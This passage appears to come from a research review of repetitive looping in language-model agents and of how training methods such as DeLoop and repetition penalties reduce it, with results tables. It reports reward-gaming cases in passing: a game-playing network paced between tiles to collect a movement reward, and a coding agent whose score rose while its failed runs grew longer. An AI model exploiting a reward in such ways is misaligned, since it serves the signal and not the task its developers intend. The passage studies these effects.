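| Repeated observations | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Runs in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |

In one unseen room, both agents had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, and both picked up the mug. The agent with the penalty finished in eight steps. The other kept issuing a command to go where it already was, and 31 of its 50 steps returned "Nothing happens." It never put the mug down or turned to another task, so nothing in the run suggests that its goal had changed.

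The agents differed in repetition before they differed in success, which supports the idea that less repetition led to more success. Around step 50 of training, the agent with the penalty repeated fewer observations (51.5% against 66.1%), but the two agents succeeded about equally often. By step 100, the agent with the penalty repeated less and succeeded more often. However, the researchers trained only one agent in each condition. Some of the gain may also have come from the feedback the penalty gave on individual steps, which a reward for success doesn't give. With 300 training steps, agents trained with the penalty succeeded on 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of tasks in WebShop, an online shopping simulation.

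A penalty can also correct a loop that another reward encouraged. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained a small neural network, not a language model, to play the opening of the video game Pokémon Red. In early trials, it paced between two tiles because movement earned a small reward, much as the bicycle agent rode in circles. They added mild penalties for visiting the same tile too often, repeating patterns of button presses and returning to recent positions. In samples of 1,000 attempts, the share with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%.

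That drop is partly a result of how loops were counted, because the penalties targeted two of the signs used to count them. Mudireddy and Patibandla didn't report how much the penalties alone improved the agent's success at the game. Like the bicycle agent, the network may have been pursuing reward all along.

### Training on outcomes alone

If long tasks select for stability, loops must become rarer even when training doesn't penalize them directly. Chen and colleagues tested part of this by training Qwen3-8B on pairs of actions. The preferred action in each pair came from a successful run, and the rejected one was a random step from a failed run. The loop rate fell to 49.5% with 3,910 pairs and to 34.7% with 8,000.

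This is a simple form of selection. Looping runs failed more often, so a random step from a failed run was more likely to be a loop, and training made such steps less likely. But the selection pressure was weak compared with DeLoop's, and success barely changed, at 25.7%. The experiment also used a fixed set of past runs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones as the agent changes.

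The researchers rewarded the model for choosing a known correct action at each step instead of using reinforcement learning on task success, because a reward that arrives once per run would have given this model little to learn from. Even then, only 2.7% of groups contained attempts with different rewards, and the loop rate stayed at 52.7%. When the researchers gave partial credit and sampled more varied actions, the share of such groups rose to 20.5% and the loop rate fell to 32.7%. The reward didn't depend on whether the model looped, so the model may have looped less because it had learned more of the right steps, as the learning-error view would predict.

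The agent that Dupty and colleagues trained without a penalty is a more direct test, since it did learn from success by reinforcement learning. Between about steps 25 and 100 of training, its success rate rose from 11.4% to 41.9%, and repeated observations fell from 69.6% to 56.9%. But it revisited places about as often, in 67.4% of moves at first and 68.9% later. Its runs also became shorter as it succeeded more, which left less time for repetition.

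The researchers also trained an agent with GiGPO, another reinforcement learning method, again without the penalty. In seen rooms, 16.7% of its observations were repeats overall, but this rose to 72% in the runs it failed. For the agent fully trained with the penalty, the figures were 8.7% and 27%. Training on outcomes can therefore produce an agent that rarely repeats itself when it succeeds but still gets stuck when it fails.

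Training can steadily reduce repetition. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports that an agent that searches research papers learned to change its search terms instead of repeating the same call. But unnecessary calls can remain common. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research with tools. In 82.8% of the runs, at least one call could have been deleted or merged with a neighbouring call.

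### When training makes agents more repetitive

Reinforcement learning can itself produce repetition. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small models, mostly with half a billion parameters, on three simple games and on WebShop. In one game, the agent chose between two slot-machine arms called Dragon and Phoenix. Before training, it considered what each name might suggest about the rewards. After 150 training steps, it wrote nearly identical sentences saying it intended to pick Dragon and would therefore pick Dragon.

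The researchers call this the Echo Trap. It differs from a loop because each run of the game contained only one choice, and the repetition was across runs. The agent's choice may even have become more stable, while its reasons had disappeared. Reasoning also shrank in Sokoban, a longer game in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, from about 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps.

The researchers suggest that an agent earns the same reward for success whether it reasoned soundly or guessed luckily, so training reinforces whatever wording came before a success. Performance then often collapsed. Attempts at the same task earning nearly identical rewards was one warning sign. In one game this began around step 40, and the average reward collapsed around step 90. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse in that game.

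In a follow-up, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that an agent's reasoning can stay varied and still ignore its situation. They split the variety of the reasoning, Z, into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X),

where X is everything the agent has in its prompt. H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies when the prompt stays the same, and I(X; Z) measures how much it depends on the prompt. During training, the dependence on the prompt often fell while the other kind of variety stayed high. The researchers trace this to tasks on which all attempts earn similar rewards. Such tasks provide little signal, so the parts of the training objective that treat every prompt alike take over. Dropping these tasks raised the best success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%.

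An agent like this could repeat a failed action because the failure barely affects what it writes next, even if its preferences haven't changed. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a related collapse in a model that predicts what an environment will return and has no task of its own to abandon. The model collapsed because many training examples shared the same long opening, and the developers fixed this by using only one turn from each run. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) also attributes collapse in small models to badly formatted tool calls, and not mainly to a loss of ability.

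An agent can have this problem even as its success rate rises. When *EvoTrainer* (2026) trained one version of a coding agent, the agent's validation score rose from 29.71 to 33.28. Its average run also grew from about 36 turns to 76, and the number of runs that a filter flagged as degenerate rose from 23 to 194. The filter flagged failed runs longer than 60 turns and runs in which the agent gave up early or never edited anything, so it didn't directly count repeated actions. Still, the agent became more successful while many of its failures became longer, which can easily happen when the reward doesn't penalise length.

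### What the agents learned

DPO trains what its name calls preferences, but in DeLoop these are between repeating a call and moving on. They don't tell the model which results to prefer. To find out what the model had learned, Chen and colleagues took 150 points at which the untrained agent had looped and rebuilt the history in several ways. They then measured how often each model made the call in question:

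| History the model received | Untrained | After DeLoop |
|---|---|---|
| From before the agent first made the call | 73.7% | 61.4% |
| The same, plus a note that the agent had proposed the call but not made it | 73.9% | 41.0% |
| Full history, including the call and its result | 16.5% | 8.3% |
| Full history with the record of the call removed | 53.3% | 20.7% |

Removing the record more than tripled how often the untrained model repeated the call, so it was already using its history to avoid many repeats. With the record removed, the trained model repeated the call in only 20.7% of cases. If DeLoop had only taught the model to use the record better, most of the loops should have returned. The trained model may have picked up other clues that the call was no longer useful, or become reluctant to make such calls late in a run.

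Part of what the model learned in training seems to be a crude habit of avoiding calls that its history mentions, even when nobody has made them. A call that has been proposed but not made is still worth making, and the untrained model ignored a note that the call had been proposed. After training, the same note lowered the rate at which the model made the call from 61.4% to 41.0%.

But the trained model was still far more likely to repeat a call when trying again was reasonable than when it was looping. At 80 other points, where an earlier identical call had returned a different result, it tried again in 36.1% of cases, down from 51.7%. In full runs, loops fell from 24.9% of steps to 2.5%, while repeated calls that returned something new fell only from 10.6% to 5.8%.

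The trained model was also quicker to finish. At another 250 points where the agent had looped, it submitted an answer as its next action 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6% before training. It took the escape recorded in the original run about a fifth of the time, both before and after training. Chen and colleagues prove that an agent that can't tell repeats from new actions can loop less only by doing less. Suppose every action after compression has at least a probability δ of being a repeat. An agent that averages at most ε repeats per task can then average at most ε/δ actions after compression. If δ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the limit is half an action per task.

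The trained model looped less even when it kept working, so taking fewer steps explains only part of the improvement. Between the sixth and tenth steps of a run, the share of steps that were loops fell from 22.3% before training to 4.1% after. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average. Both models solved those tasks in 30.1% of runs, but the trained model averaged 2.7 steps and the untrained model 13.0, so most of the untrained model's extra steps achieved nothing.

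Unlike training, changing the harness didn't make the agent less inclined to repeat itself. One change was a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. The untrained agent still proposed repeated calls in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker, compared with 69.8% without it, while DeLoop reduced this to 13.6%. Giving the agent a summary that listed its past actions didn't help either, and it looped in 62.7% of runs. Missing information therefore can't explain all the loops, since many persisted when the agent had that information.

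Dupty and colleagues' agent seems to have learned something about its surroundings as well as a habit of not repeating itself. With the penalty, 82.4% of its actions in seen rooms were possible, compared with 68.0% without it. After an impossible action, its next action was possible 59.9% of the time with the penalty and 47.2% without it. An agent that had only learned not to repeat itself could have kept trying different impossible actions.

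### Whether the change carries over to other tasks

DeLoop's effect carried over to benchmarks outside the training data. Qwen3-8B, trained only on CodeGym pairs, looped in 6.4% of runs on a web research benchmark, down from 22.4% before training. Qwen3-32B, also trained only on CodeGym, looped in 54.5% of ALFWorld runs, down from 64.9%, and succeeded in 42.5%, up from 33.6%. If training had given the agents a preference between particular results, such as one design over another, that preference would have had little effect in tasks with quite different options.

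A version of the 8B model trained on pairs from several environments looped less in two environments it hadn't seen, but it didn't succeed more often. In AppWorld, the share of runs with loops fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, while success went from 7.0% to 5.8%. In ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, loops fell from 96.5% to 83.5% of runs and success went from 3.5% to 1.5%. The drops in success are small and could be chance, but if the model had become much better at using its history in general, its success rate would probably have risen. A habit of not repeating calls would also carry over to new environments, and it would reduce loops whether or not the agent knew what to do next.

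The unseen rooms in ALFWorld are a narrower test. They show that the agent hadn't just memorised the training rooms, but the types of task were the same as in training.

None of these studies measured whether an agent's preferences were stable within a run. Chen and colleagues came closest by counting cases in which an agent called a tool with one set of arguments, then another, then the first again. This alternation occurred in 3.4% of Qwen3-8B's compressed runs and made up 0.3% of its actions, compared with 24.8% for exact loops. Compression left the frequency of alternation about the same but multiplied exact loops nearly fourfold. DeLoop reduced alternation to 0.1% of actions. However, alternating arguments can be part of an ordinary search, and CodeGym tasks rarely require a choice between two equally good designs.

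The studies also didn't vary the length of the training tasks, although the claim under test is about long tasks. Researchers could train copies of one model on short and long versions of the same coding tasks, rewarding only success. They could then have each copy choose between designs at several points in a run, as in the experiment proposed earlier, after removing the record of its previous choices. If only the copy trained on long tasks kept choosing the same design, that would be evidence of selection for stable preferences.
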